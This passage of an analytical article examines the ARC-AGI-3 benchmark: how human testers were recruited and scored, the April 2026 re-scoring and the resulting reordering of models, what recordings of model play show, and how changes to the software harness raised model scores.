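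The foundation also left out public scores because it considered the public games "materially easier" than the hidden ones, so a public score would make a model look better than it was. OpenAI's figures from July are consistent with this. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, while its official score was 7.8%. By November, however, ARC Prize described the public set in its testing policy as harder than the semi-private one and told developers to expect higher scores on the hidden games. The policy gives no reason for the reversal. The risk of copying is enough to justify leaving out public scores, but it is now doubtful that they would always overstate a model's performance.

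## What the human trials found

ARC Prize launched the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people finished every level of each game the first time they saw it, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score averaged over 55 games. On the efficiency measure, the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games.

### How the foundation tested people

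Over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games online during the preview in the summer of 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*. Online players are a poor basis for comparison, because nobody knows whether they have practised or seen someone else's solution, so ARC Prize tested people in person at a centre in San Francisco for the full benchmark.

Small groups came in on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays for 90-minute sessions. The foundation paid each person $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. Testers tried about nine games in a session and had one attempt at each. About ten people played each game. Nobody told the testers that the test was connected to ARC Prize or AI.

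The testers varied in age, education, income and occupation, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. Chollet described a large fraction of them as unemployed or under-employed. But they lived near San Francisco and chose to spend 90 minutes on a paid test, and ARC Prize calls them a "small uncontrolled panel". Their results are good evidence that the games require no special training, but weaker evidence of how people in general would do.

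The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Three weeks after the launch, ARC Prize put the number of participants at 458, and in September it said about 500. It has not explained the difference. One guess is that 458 is the number left after ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people made little effort.

There were also only about six attempts per participant and seven per candidate game, while the other figures suggest nine and ten. The exclusions may account for some of this gap. The foundation may also have dropped or revised some candidates before ten people had played them.

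In September, ARC Prize referred readers to an "ARC-AGI-3 human testing paper". It does not appear to have published a separate paper of that name and may have meant the human-testing chapter of the technical paper.

### What "100%" means

A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had independently finished all its levels. If fewer did, it went back to its developer, who could see where people had got stuck, watch recordings of their play and revise the game. The human score of 100% therefore follows from the entry rule, and would have been the same however many candidate games the foundation had to discard.

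Two finishers out of ten is a lenient standard. If each tester has a one-in-five chance of finishing a game, the game has about a 62% chance of passing. If each tester's chance is one in ten, the game still has about a 26% chance. Some games had more than ten testers, which made a second finisher more likely.

The foundation had used "100%" similarly for ARC-AGI-2. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explained that 100% meant at least two people had solved each task at least partially. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on that test's 120 semi-private tasks. Nobody is known to have scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's 55 semi-private games either. At nine games per session, a tester would have needed seven visits to try them all.

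momom2 called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The accusation goes too far, because the foundation published its entry rule. But the slogan does compare a whole panel's successes with a single model's efficiency.

ARC Prize responds that what matters is whether humans can solve the games. In April, it restated its core claim as "ARC-AGI-3 is 100% solvable by humans", which is more precise than the slogan. If untrained people can finish a game within minutes, the game does not require expert knowledge, and a system with general intelligence should be able to finish it too. The failure of other testers does not affect this argument.

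The argument supports comparing people and models by which games they can finish. The panel finished every game, while the four models probably finished none or almost none. The gap in efficiency is also very large: the average tester scored about 48% on the public games, and the best model scored 0.37% on the hidden ones.

The human baseline also includes only people who completed the level in question, so a model that matches it has matched successful players rather than typical ones. Other benchmarks, such as AI GameStore, count everyone who played. *VISTA* (2026), which tests models on several sets of games, reports that AI GameStore gave each of 106 people ten games, with two minutes for each, and set 100 at the median score of all players. A model that scores 100 there has matched a typical player.

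Using the second-best human result as the baseline at launch made it stricter on easy levels than on hard ones. All ten testers finished the game r11l, so the baseline on each of its levels beat eight other people's results. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so the baseline there was the worse of their two results.

### How the average tester did

In April the foundation released detailed results for the 25 public games. Testers played them 342 times and finished the whole game 145 times, or 42%. The rate varied greatly between games:

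| Game | Levels | Plays | Finished the game | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The game lp85 has so many plays because it was already part of the 2025 preview. Without it, the overall rate is 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the testers finished. The foundation says that "typically five or more" people finished a game, which is true of 16 of the games.

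People who failed had often made a lot of progress. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 testers completed six or more of the nine levels. In su15, ten of the 13 got no further than level 4. Some testers did not complete a single level, which would score 0% for a person or a model. This happened in seven of the 50 plays across the five games that had exactly ten testers.

OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% under RHAE. The released table makes this plausible. Because later levels carry more weight, someone who completes five of seven levels can score at most 15/28, or 54%, however few moves they make. Applying this limit to every play and averaging over the 25 games gives a ceiling between 59% and 64%. The ceiling is a range because the table lists the levels reached only for the ten best plays of each game. The average tester therefore lost about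 40 points to unfinished levels and a further 11 to 16 to extra moves.

This narrows momom2's estimate that average human performance was between 40% and 80%, at least for the public games. OpenAI made its estimate in July, when the baseline was already the median tester. The stricter baseline used at launch, the second-best tester, would have lowered it. If the second-best tester needed about 90% as many actions as the median tester, judging roughly from the published baselines, each level score would fall by about a fifth and the average tester would score around 40%.

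That is still more than 100 times Gemini's score, although Gemini played different games. The foundation has not released results for individual hidden games, so the average human score on the 55 games the models played is unknown. At launch the foundation considered those games harder for both people and AI, which would lower the human average. Chollet said between two and eight people finished each game, usually five or more. If that holds for the hidden games, the human average there is probably well above 1%.

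The 42% finishing rate also partly measures patience. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes and the median unsuccessful one 5.9, although the designers had allowed for about 20 minutes per game. Most people who failed had therefore stopped early. They had reason to leave a hard game for an easier one, since they had an hour and a half for several games and earned the extra $5 only for games they finished.

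Liu and colleagues gave people more reason to persist. They recruited participants online, assigned each of them three public games, allowed up to an hour per game and paid for the extra time. Anyone who gave up on a game lost the chance to play the remaining ones. The 64 people in their data finished 144 games. If everyone started all three games, they finished 75% of the 192 they started.

That rate is too inflated to compare directly with 42%. Participants first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes, and the data include only completed games, so anyone who finished none is missing. The study still independently confirms that untrained people can finish all 25 public games. It also suggests why persistence matters. In the 144 completed games, the researchers counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal, about seven per game, and players recovered from 916 of them.

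### Whether people and models played under the same conditions

ARC Prize wrote that "Humans and AI received identical information." It explained that both received the same "system prompt" and a list of the available actions, and that neither was told this was an ARC test. The wording can hardly have been identical, because three of the five sentences in the models' prompt explain what the harness does with a reply. But the claim is fair on the essential point, since neither the humans nor the models were told the rules or how to win.

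People and models had the same information but played under different conditions. People had about ten minutes per game if they divided their session evenly, while a model could reason for as long as its settings allowed. But the models had an action limit on each level, and the foundation's published account of the human tests doesn't mention one. Without a limit, a person who wasted hundreds of moves on the first level could still work out the game and finish it.

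People could also learn from one game to the next. Each game was new to them, but by the fifth or sixth they would have known that levels get harder, that a shrinking row of dots may be a move counter, and that clicking at random can be useful. The foundation compared an official model run to a person "walking into our testing center for the first time", but that description fits a tester's first game better than their ninth. The published procedure for the models describes no way for them to carry lessons from one game to another.

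Human testers and models also differed in what they could remember. ARC Prize noted that its testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so they had to keep everything in their heads. Models could write notes in their replies, but in the official harness they apparently lost any reasoning they left out of those replies, which a person could have remembered. This was probably a serious handicap, since OpenAI nearly tripled a later model's score on the public games by keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories.

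The most obvious difference is that people saw a coloured picture, while the models, in the harness OpenAI described, read each frame as text. A person sees at once that a group of cells forms a key or a wall, but a model has to work this out from 4,096 numbers, and must compare them with the 4,096 in another frame to detect what has moved. The foundation did not think perception was the obstacle.

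*DiG-bench* (2026) offers some evidence that the format did matter. Its researchers rebuilt five public games in a text-based framework to test how much of the difficulty came from visual and spatial reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for humans. The medians were almost equal, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for humans.

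The rebuilt games were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that text cannot reproduce. A text description may also make a game easier by identifying the objects that matter. The result therefore doesn't show how Gemini would have scored on the official games if it had seen them as people do. But the 0.37% is hard to attribute to a general inability to discover unknown rules by experiment, since Gemini did so in all five games once the spatial part was reduced.

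## The April 2026 re-scoring and the order of the models

On 14 April 2026, the day it released the human results, ARC Prize changed two scoring rules. It moved the human baseline on each level from the second-best tester to the median tester and raised the most a player can earn on a level from 100% to 115%. Six days later, a revised version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gave new scores for the four launch models. Claude Opus 4.6 was now first, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

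### The new rules

By then, people and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards (records of play) for the public games, and ARC Prize based both changes on them. The median baseline reduces the role of luck. ARC Prize considers incomplete information a natural part of these games, but it did not want one unlucky early choice to decide a level's score. The higher cap lets a player make up for a single weak level with strong ones.

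To find the median, ARC Prize ranks the testers who finished a level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or whichever of the middle two took more actions if there is an even number of testers. The baseline moves from second place to sixth if all ten testers finished a level, but stays at second if only two or three did. The change made scoring more lenient on the easy levels and left it the same on the hardest ones, including the last level of bp35.

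The April version of the paper gives the new formula, where h is again the human baseline and a the model's number of actions:

level score S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The game score is still the weighted average of the level scores, but it now has a cap of its own. If a player finishes k of a game's n levels, the game score can't exceed

game cap = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A player who finishes five levels of a six-level game can score at most 15/21, or 71%. Without this cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on those five levels would score 94% despite not finishing the last and hardest one.

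The paper's formula and text give different caps on a level's score. The formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can be worth up to 132%. The text gives a maximum of 115%, as do the foundation's announcement and documentation. The difference matters only for players who beat the baseline. For example, a player might easily beat it on the first five levels of a six-level game and need 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on the last. This player would have scored 84% under the old rules. With the same baselines, the player would score 100% under the new formula, but 95% if the maximum were 115% per level.

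A model that finishes only the first level of a game gains nothing from either version of the cap, because the game cap limits its score for the game to that level's ordinary share. Models scoring below 1% could gain mainly from the easier baseline.

### Two sets of launch scores

Both versions of the paper have 27 March 2026 printed on the first page, and the April version still presents its figures as the scores "at release".

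| Model | March version | April version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Max (Anthropic) | 0.25% (3rd) | 0.50% (1st) | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% (1st) | 0.40% (2nd) | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, High (OpenAI) | 0.26% (2nd) | 0.20% (3rd) | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.20, Beta 0309 Reasoning (xAI) | 0.00% (4th) | 0.10% (4th) | +0.10 |

All the April figures end in zero, so the foundation probably rounded them to one decimal place and printed an extra digit. In that case Gemini's score may not have changed, since 0.37% rounds to 0.4%.

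ARC Prize had announced that the new rules would raise both human and AI scores slightly, by 0.5 percentage points. That increase would have more than doubled Gemini's score. None of the four models gained as much, and one model's score fell. The foundation may have calculated the 0.5 points from other results, such as the public scorecards, but it does not say how it got the figure.

### Why GPT-5.4's score should not have fallen

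If the foundation had simply applied the new rules to its March records of play, no game score could have gone down, and neither could the average. The median finisher never needs fewer actions than the second-best one, so the ratio h/a stays the same or rises on every level. Raising the level cap can't lower a score. The game cap can't either, because no level was worth more than 100% under the old rules, so no game score could exceed that cap.

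Rounding doesn't explain the fall in GPT-5.4's score either. A score printed as 0.26% is at least 0.255%, and one that rounds to 0.2% is below 0.25%, so the score did fall, though possibly by very little.

Grok's rise is almost as hard to explain. Its March score was below 0.005%, and its new score, which rounds to 0.1%, must be at least 0.05%, more than ten times its March score. Because the formula squares the ratio, the baseline would have had to more than triple on at least one level that Grok had finished. Among the 15 public games with baselines published for both before and after the change, the largest increase in a game's total baseline was 62%. If Grok had finished no levels in March, the new rules could not have given it any points.

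The doubling of Opus's score is easier to reconcile with the rules. It would require a baseline about 40% higher on the levels that Opus finished. This is possible if Opus finished them slowly and they were easy levels on which the median tester was much slower than the second-best. But the total baseline of those 15 public games rose by only 11%. An 11% increase on every level would have raised each model's score by at most about a quarter, to 0.46% for Gemini, 0.32% for GPT-5.4 and 0.31% for Opus, in the same order as before.

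At least one of the changes must therefore have another cause, which the foundation's documentation doesn't give. The April entry in ARC Prize's list of software changes covers the two scoring rules, a 24-hour limit on open scorecards, and new versions of 15 public games. It doesn't mention model scores, and the notes to the ARC Prize leaderboard don't cover the re-scoring. The foundation marks missing tasks as incorrect, so completing them later could have raised Opus's or Grok's score but could not have lowered GPT-5.4's.

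The simplest explanation is that the foundation ran the models again, since a second run could have moved each score in either direction. Four new runs would have cost about $20,000 at the March prices. The foundation may have had to repeat them if it revised hidden games along with the public ones. It may also have found and corrected an error in the first results. These explanations are guesses. Anyone quoting a launch score needs to specify the version of the paper, because both versions have the same title and printed date.

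### How much the order meant

GPT-5.4 ranked first on the launch-day chart, Gemini in the March paper and Opus in the April paper, all within four weeks. Grok was last on all three lists and was the only model whose rank did not change.

In March, Gemini led GPT-5.4 by 0.11 percentage points, little more than the credit for one opening level. GPT-5.4's entire score was 0.26%, which is what a model would earn by finishing the first two levels of one six-level game as efficiently as the human.

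A simple calculation shows roughly how easily chance could produce such a lead. It assumes that all games have six levels and that a model earns credit only by finishing first levels at human efficiency, with the same probability in every game. Gemini's March score then corresponds to about four successes in 55 games, and GPT-5.4's to three. Two equally capable models with averages in this range would finish different numbers of first levels in about 85% of comparisons, and would differ by two or more in more than half of all comparisons. A one-level lead is therefore almost no evidence that the leader is better.

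The next two models ARC Prize tested did not make the order of the models clearer. It reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same hidden set. GPT-5.5 scored higher than its predecessor had in either version of the paper, but lower than the 0.50% that the April version gives for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored lower than both of Opus 4.6's scores.

These scores don't show that Anthropic's newer model was worse at learning games. The difference between 0.50% and 0.18% is worth just under four first levels. Under the same assumptions as before, two equally good models would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison in six. Finishing three levels of a single game would also account for the difference.

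Squaring makes the order of low scores even less informative, because it gives so much weight to a few efficient wins. A model that finishes the first level of one game as efficiently as a human outranks a model that finishes the first level of 15 games of the same length but takes four times as many actions as a human. Each of those 15 levels earns only a sixteenth as much. Many people would call the second model the better player. A count of finished levels beside each score would show the difference, but the paper doesn't include one.

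A model can win an early level efficiently without understanding the game. When ARC Prize examined Opus 4.7's play on the public games, it found that the model had finished the first level of ka59 with a wrong idea of what clicking did. ARC Prize attributed the win to coincidence and a forgiving level. Opus scored 2.04% on ka59. In ar25, it understood the first level correctly but used many more moves, and scored 0.15%.

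These problems shrink as scores rise. In July, according to ARC Prize's list of results, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 0.32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. A few lucky first levels can't explain a gap that large, because even a model that finished the first level of all 55 games at human efficiency would score only 4.8% if each game had six levels. In September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness, and one first level more or less would hardly change that score.

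### What repeated runs would add

ARC Prize's policy of using a single run saves money and limits how often the hidden games are sent outside the foundation. One run may be enough for a model scoring 60%, but when scores are near zero, there is no way to tell whether a difference between models comes from ability or luck.

Running each model several times would show how much its score varies when nothing else changes, and whether it wins the same games each time. Winning the same first level in all three of three runs suggests that the model can reliably work out that level, while winning it only once suggests that it sometimes finds the answer by chance. Three runs of all four launch models would have cost about $60,000.

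On the assumptions above, the difference between Gemini's and GPT-5.4's scores would typically vary by about 0.23 points from one pair of runs to the next (one standard deviation), twice the 0.11-point lead. Averaging reduces this variation with the square root of the number of runs. To settle the order by making the lead twice as large as its remaining uncertainty, the foundation would have needed about 17 runs of each model, at a total cost of roughly $126,000. Fewer runs would be enough if the models tended to win the same games every time, but more would be needed if part of their credit came from second or third levels, which are worth more.

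Repeating the runs also can't correct for the choice of games. With only three or four successes among 55 games, a model may lead because the set happens to contain one game that suits it, and it would keep that advantage in every run. Testing on more games would help, but the foundation reserves its other 55 hidden games for the prize competition.

Repeated runs also wouldn't reveal a handicap built into the test set-up, since it would affect every run. When OpenAI changed two settings in the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, an increase more than 200 times as large as Gemini's March lead.

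## What recordings of play show

A model can score close to zero for many reasons, such as misreading the screen, never learning what the keys do, or learning what they do and then losing track. The foundation records every move of a run, along with any reasoning the model's provider returns, so readers can look for where a game went wrong.

On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published a study of 160 such recordings, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 play the 25 public games. Each model played each game about three times. Neither was among the four launch models, but both appeared within weeks of the launch and also scored below 1% on the hidden games.

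The ARC Prize Foundation first wrote a correct strategy for every game. It then asked two coding agents (programs in which a model reads files and runs code on its own), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to compare the players' reasoning with these strategies and find the mistakes. Finally, it looked for mistakes that recurred across games and models, and a person checked the findings. The foundation described three recurring failures and called the first the most common, but gave no counts.

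### Correct observations that never became a rule

In the game cd82, the player rotates a container and dips it to reproduce a painted target in the top left of the screen. By step 4, Opus knew which action rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another action pour paint. It only had to rotate the container the right way and then dip it. According to ARC Prize, Opus never did this, and it scored 0% on the game.

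Something similar happened in cn04, where the player has to join shapes. By step 23, Opus had worked out how to rotate a shape and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following a false sign of progress in the top row. People can find the aim unclear too. One participant recorded by Liu and colleagues was unsure how the red endpoints should meet and reported understanding this only after completing the level.

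Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, documented the same kind of failure more precisely with another model, a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They re-ran recorded games of ls20 on the game's own code to see exactly which objects each player had touched. The third level is the first where the key must be the right colour. The model mentioned the new colour tile at the start of this level in all four of its plays, and once called it a "color wheel". In three of them it still walked to the exit with the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player stepped on the colour tile before the tile that turns the key.

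The comparison with the human recordings favors the humans, because six of the seven recorded players finished the whole game. But the model had a complete record of its own play and could search it with code, so a lack of access to earlier moves can't fully explain why it noticed the tile but failed to use it.

### An unfamiliar game mistaken for a known one

GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ls20, the game in which the player changes a key to match the exit. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's guess that the game could be "more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". Breakout is an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and nothing in ls20 works that way.

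Across the recordings, ARC Prize found models comparing the games they were playing to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. It argued that the models built a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing things the game didn't contain.

The Decoder went further and wrote that the Breakout assumption had ended any chance of progress in ls20. The quoted passage doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the model considered Breakout, not that it kept playing as if the guess were true. The passage begins "Then again, it could be", so Breakout seems to have been one guess among several.

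People compare the games with familiar ones about as often as successful AI systems do, so the comparisons alone can't explain the failures. Whether the player abandons a bad comparison matters more. The participant who saw a Mario pipe in bp35 gave up the idea after testing it. Liu and colleagues recorded 15 false conclusions about the rules in the human games, and players later corrected 11 of them (73%). In successful games by AI systems, the models corrected 451 of 593 (76%). Those systems used later models than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, in more elaborate harnesses, so the figures don't show how often those two corrected their false conclusions.

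People and models differed more in how they explored. Of the actions people took to gather information, 41% had no particular theory behind them, compared with 11% for the models. A player who rarely tries something just to see what happens depends more on a good first guess. The comparison is inexact, though, because another 36% of the models' information-gathering actions mixed several purposes.

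### A level won on a false theory

Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions. If it earned credit for no other level, its score of 2.04% on the game implies that it took at most about one and a half times as many actions as the human baseline.

But Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character. ARC Prize explained that the game is about matching shapes and pushing. GPT-5.5 correctly described the same screen as having two target outlines and a second character that the player can switch to. Clicking may therefore have switched characters, which could easily look like teleporting. On the second level, Opus relied on its theory and planned to fill each target by clicking it, and it never recovered.

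The ls20 recordings studied by Aioanei and colleagues show how a model can win without correcting a false theory of the game. Their model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key so that it matched the exit. It noticed the flash that signals a match but concluded that it had collected the plus. Under both explanations the exit would now open, so reaching it couldn't show the model which was right. It corrected itself nine replies after the flash.

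In 9 of 18 human games, the player turned the key again before going to the exit. This undid the match and took extra moves, but it also let the player see again what the plus does. The researchers caution that people may have had other reasons for going back. If some did it to learn, the extra moves lowered their score on that level, even though what they learned could help on later ones.

### How Opus and GPT-5.5 differed

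ARC Prize explained the contrast in terms of compression, which means reducing many observations to a short rule. It said Opus "had the wrong compression", while GPT-5.5 "failed to compress". Opus settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but didn't turn it into a plan.

In ar25, the player controls mirrored movement. Opus recognised this by step 4 and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations. In ka59, GPT-5.5 described the game better than Opus but never committed to its description, whereas Opus won a level with a worse one. Neither committing to one explanation nor continuing to consider others was clearly better overall, since GPT-5.5 had the higher official score.

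This contrast is less certain than the individual examples because the foundation obtained the two models' reasoning in different ways. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the default tests, so the foundation ran it in a separate "analysis mode" designed to draw out fuller descriptions of how the model interpreted the game and chose its moves. Its official score did not come from that mode. A model that has to explain its interpretation may list more possibilities, so the analysis mode could have caused some of GPT-5.5's apparent indecision. It could also have changed how the model played.

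The coding agents that did the first reading could also see the correct strategy. Knowing the answer makes it easy to treat a passing remark as a discovery and everything afterwards as a failure to use it. A person checked the findings, but ARC Prize does not report how many recordings that person watched or how often the agents were wrong. By contrast, Liu and colleagues, who also used a model to judge when players had understood a rule, reviewed 100 of its judgements by hand and found 97 correct.

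Chance also affects individual recordings. Aioanei and colleagues took four failed plays by their Qwen model, restored the board and conversation to an earlier point in each, and let the model continue ten times from there. Without any help, it completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. One failed attempt at cd82 is therefore weak evidence that Opus could never have solved it. Bad luck much less plausibly explains failure across nearly all the games.

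### Evidence about the launch models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the four launch models, and there is little evidence about how they played. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a post-launch interview, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described early failures in which models he didn't name misidentified the game as Battleships or Pac-Man and could not drop that interpretation.

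The interviewer mentioned a post by a Google researcher who had found the line "I think this is ACTIVISION TENNIS" in Gemini's reasoning during a game. This is the closest thing to a published recording of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is a second-hand report of one line, and the interview doesn't specify the version of Gemini. The line fits the pattern in the May study, but it doesn't show whether the idea affected Gemini's play.

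Push to Talk also reported that no general commercial model had yet finished any level of vc33, the clicking game with the containers. In ARC Prize's own tests, six of ten people finished all seven levels and one finished none. Since people need fewer than five actions on the first level, the usual action limit would have given a model fewer than 25 clicks to find the right places. Failure under that limit shows that the models didn't understand the level quickly, but they might have understood it with more attempts.

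### Failure to learn or failure to remember

A recording can't show what a model would have done with a better memory. On the second level of ar25, Opus discovered the new rule at step 227, that the player can move the mirror's axis, but then turned to imaginary rules about punching holes. The harness that OpenAI described in July could hold at most about 42 frames. If the same limit applied in the spring, Opus could no longer see any frame from before about step 185, including those that had shown it how the mirror worked, so it may have gone wrong because it was confused or because it had lost that evidence.

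GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what game it was playing, which is also what one would expect from a model that has to interpret the screen afresh on every turn. Prompted by the May study, OpenAI read the attempts of its later model GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of that model's confusion to the harness discarding its reasoning.

Forgetting is a poorer explanation for some of Opus's mistakes. In cd82, Opus made its two observations only two steps apart, so the harness would not have dropped the first frame, although it may have discarded the reasoning in between. In ka59, Opus erred by keeping its false theory from one level to the next.

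Models could also keep notes in their replies. ARC Prize later found that GPT-6 Astra used its own compact shorthand to carry forward objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. A model that forgot a rule because it hadn't written it down could therefore have done so, though its instructions didn't warn it that it would need notes.

Even Astra lost track of rules more often when it had to rely on notes. Liu and colleagues compared its public recordings in both of the foundation's harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised, or 25%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps its reasoning, it drifted away from 4 of 132, or 3%. The Provider Adapter recordings show less of its reasoning in readable form, so some drift there may have gone undetected. Still, the large difference suggests that at least some of the drift in the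 May recordings came from the set-up.

The evidence on the launch models is mixed. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the public games when it had code tools and a complete record of its play. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18 of the 70 original text games in *DiG-bench*, even though it had its reasoning and full history available. It won 69 when it was told the rules, so it could follow rules much better than it could discover them. However, the hidden rules in those games are harder than ARC-AGI-3's, and Gemini discovered the rules in all five of the text games modelled on ARC-AGI-3.

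## Experiments that changed the software around the models

Researchers have to keep the model and change the harness to find out whether the model would have played better with a different memory. Several groups have done this, three of them with a launch model (Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). Most experiments used the 25 public games, but the foundation's test of GPT-6 Astra used the hidden ones.

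### Letting a model search its history

The Duke University team built its pre-launch harness for the games ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness stores the history of play outside the context window, and the model writes Python code to retrieve what it needs. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people use.

With this harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 and 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that such success doesn't carry over to unseen games. But tr87 was not one of the three games the team had worked with, so the 97.1% is itself a success on an unseen game. The bp35 score shows only that the harness didn't help on every game, and few human testers finished bp35 either.

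The same team later tested a similar design on all 25 games. In the harness that Fox and colleagues call PRO-LONG, the model runs as a coding agent. After every action, the harness logs the action number, the level, the model's plan, the move and the resulting grid in a text file. It does not summarise or delete anything. The model can search this log with text commands or Python before it submits its next moves, up to 20 at a time. Each game stops after 500 actions.

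For comparison, the team ran the same coding agent without the log. This agent received the current grid, kept recent turns in its context window and could save its own notes and programs. Adding the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with the log, so it must have scored between 21% and 27% without it. GPT-5.5 rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

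The team also varied what GPT-5.5 could do with the log:

| Tools available | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Most of the gain came from Python, which lets a model compare grids exactly. The model's own notes mattered much less once it had the log. When the team erased the agent's saved files after every turn, its score hardly changed with the log (40.7%) but fell by about four points without it. Shrinking the context window to about a quarter of its usual size also did no harm if the model had the log. Apparently the model could work without its whole history in context if it could retrieve the relevant part.

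The log helped more in some games than in others. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In cd82, the paint-dipping game, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log, because the current screen shows most of what a player needs. Opus 4.7 had scored 0% on cd82 in the foundation's own tests, so the lack of a long-term record probably doesn't explain that failure, though code tools or better instructions might have prevented it.

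The instructions in these experiments told the model that a rising score means a cleared level, that most games limit the number of moves, and that groups of connected cells might be the player, walls or goals. They also asked the model to use few actions. The official prompt contains none of this. Since the agents with and without the log received nearly the same advice, the log accounts for the difference between them, but not for the whole gap between 42.4% and Opus's official score.

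### Symbolica's 36% on launch day

On launch day, the AI company Symbolica reported a much higher score for Opus 4.6 than the foundation had. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a score of 36.08% on the public games. The model passed 113 of 182 levels and finished seven of the 25 games, at a cost of $1,005.

In Symbolica's harness, Arcgentica, one copy of the model directs the others and never plays. It delegates to four kinds of helper, which explore the game, form theories, test them and carry out solutions. The helpers report in short summaries and store their findings in a shared memory, so the directing copy's context window fills slowly. Fox and colleagues later recalculated Arcgentica's score as 39.0% under the April rules.

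Symbolica compared its result with the official 0.25% for Opus, which had cost $8,900. Its chart caption presents both as results on the public set, but the official score comes from the 55 hidden games. Symbolica also ran Opus at "High" reasoning, while the foundation used "Max". Symbolica evidently didn't apply the official action limit, since its agent took nearly 4,000 actions on the sixth level of tr87. Because of these differences in testing, the harness can't account for the whole 144-fold difference in scores.

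Critics objected that the public games were easier than the hidden ones, and the foundation said the same at the time. The objection is much weaker now because the foundation has since reversed its view. In its testing policy, ARC Prize also treats a public and a hidden score as in good agreement if they are within 15 points of each other.

Another objection was that the developers already knew the games. They had worked with ls20, ft09 and vc33 before the launch, but Symbolica's scores for individual games show no sign that this helped. Its agent averaged 34% on those three games and 36% on the other 22, and it scored only 7% on ls20, the best-known game.

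Chollet's objection was about the format rather than particular games. On Hacker News, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv repeated the developers' claim that the harness was not specific to the ARC tests. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both may be partly right, because Symbolica built Arcgentica from a general software kit but wrote its prompts for this benchmark. Developers can also try many versions of a prompt on the public games and keep the one that scores best. This inflates the score even if no line of the prompt gives away a solution, and measuring the inflation would require a test on hidden games. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Arcgentica.

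### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, since the same model had finished commercial video games. In a July experiment, they replaced the two features of the official harness that removed earlier information from the model's context: discarding private reasoning and rolling truncation at 175,000 characters. They added no tools or advice about the games.

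The first replacement was *retained reasoning*. Each request to the model refers back to the previous one, so the private reasoning from earlier turns stays available. The second was *compaction*, in which the history is replaced by a summary when the history grows too long. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributed much of the reduction to Sol no longer having to interpret the game from scratch before each move. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

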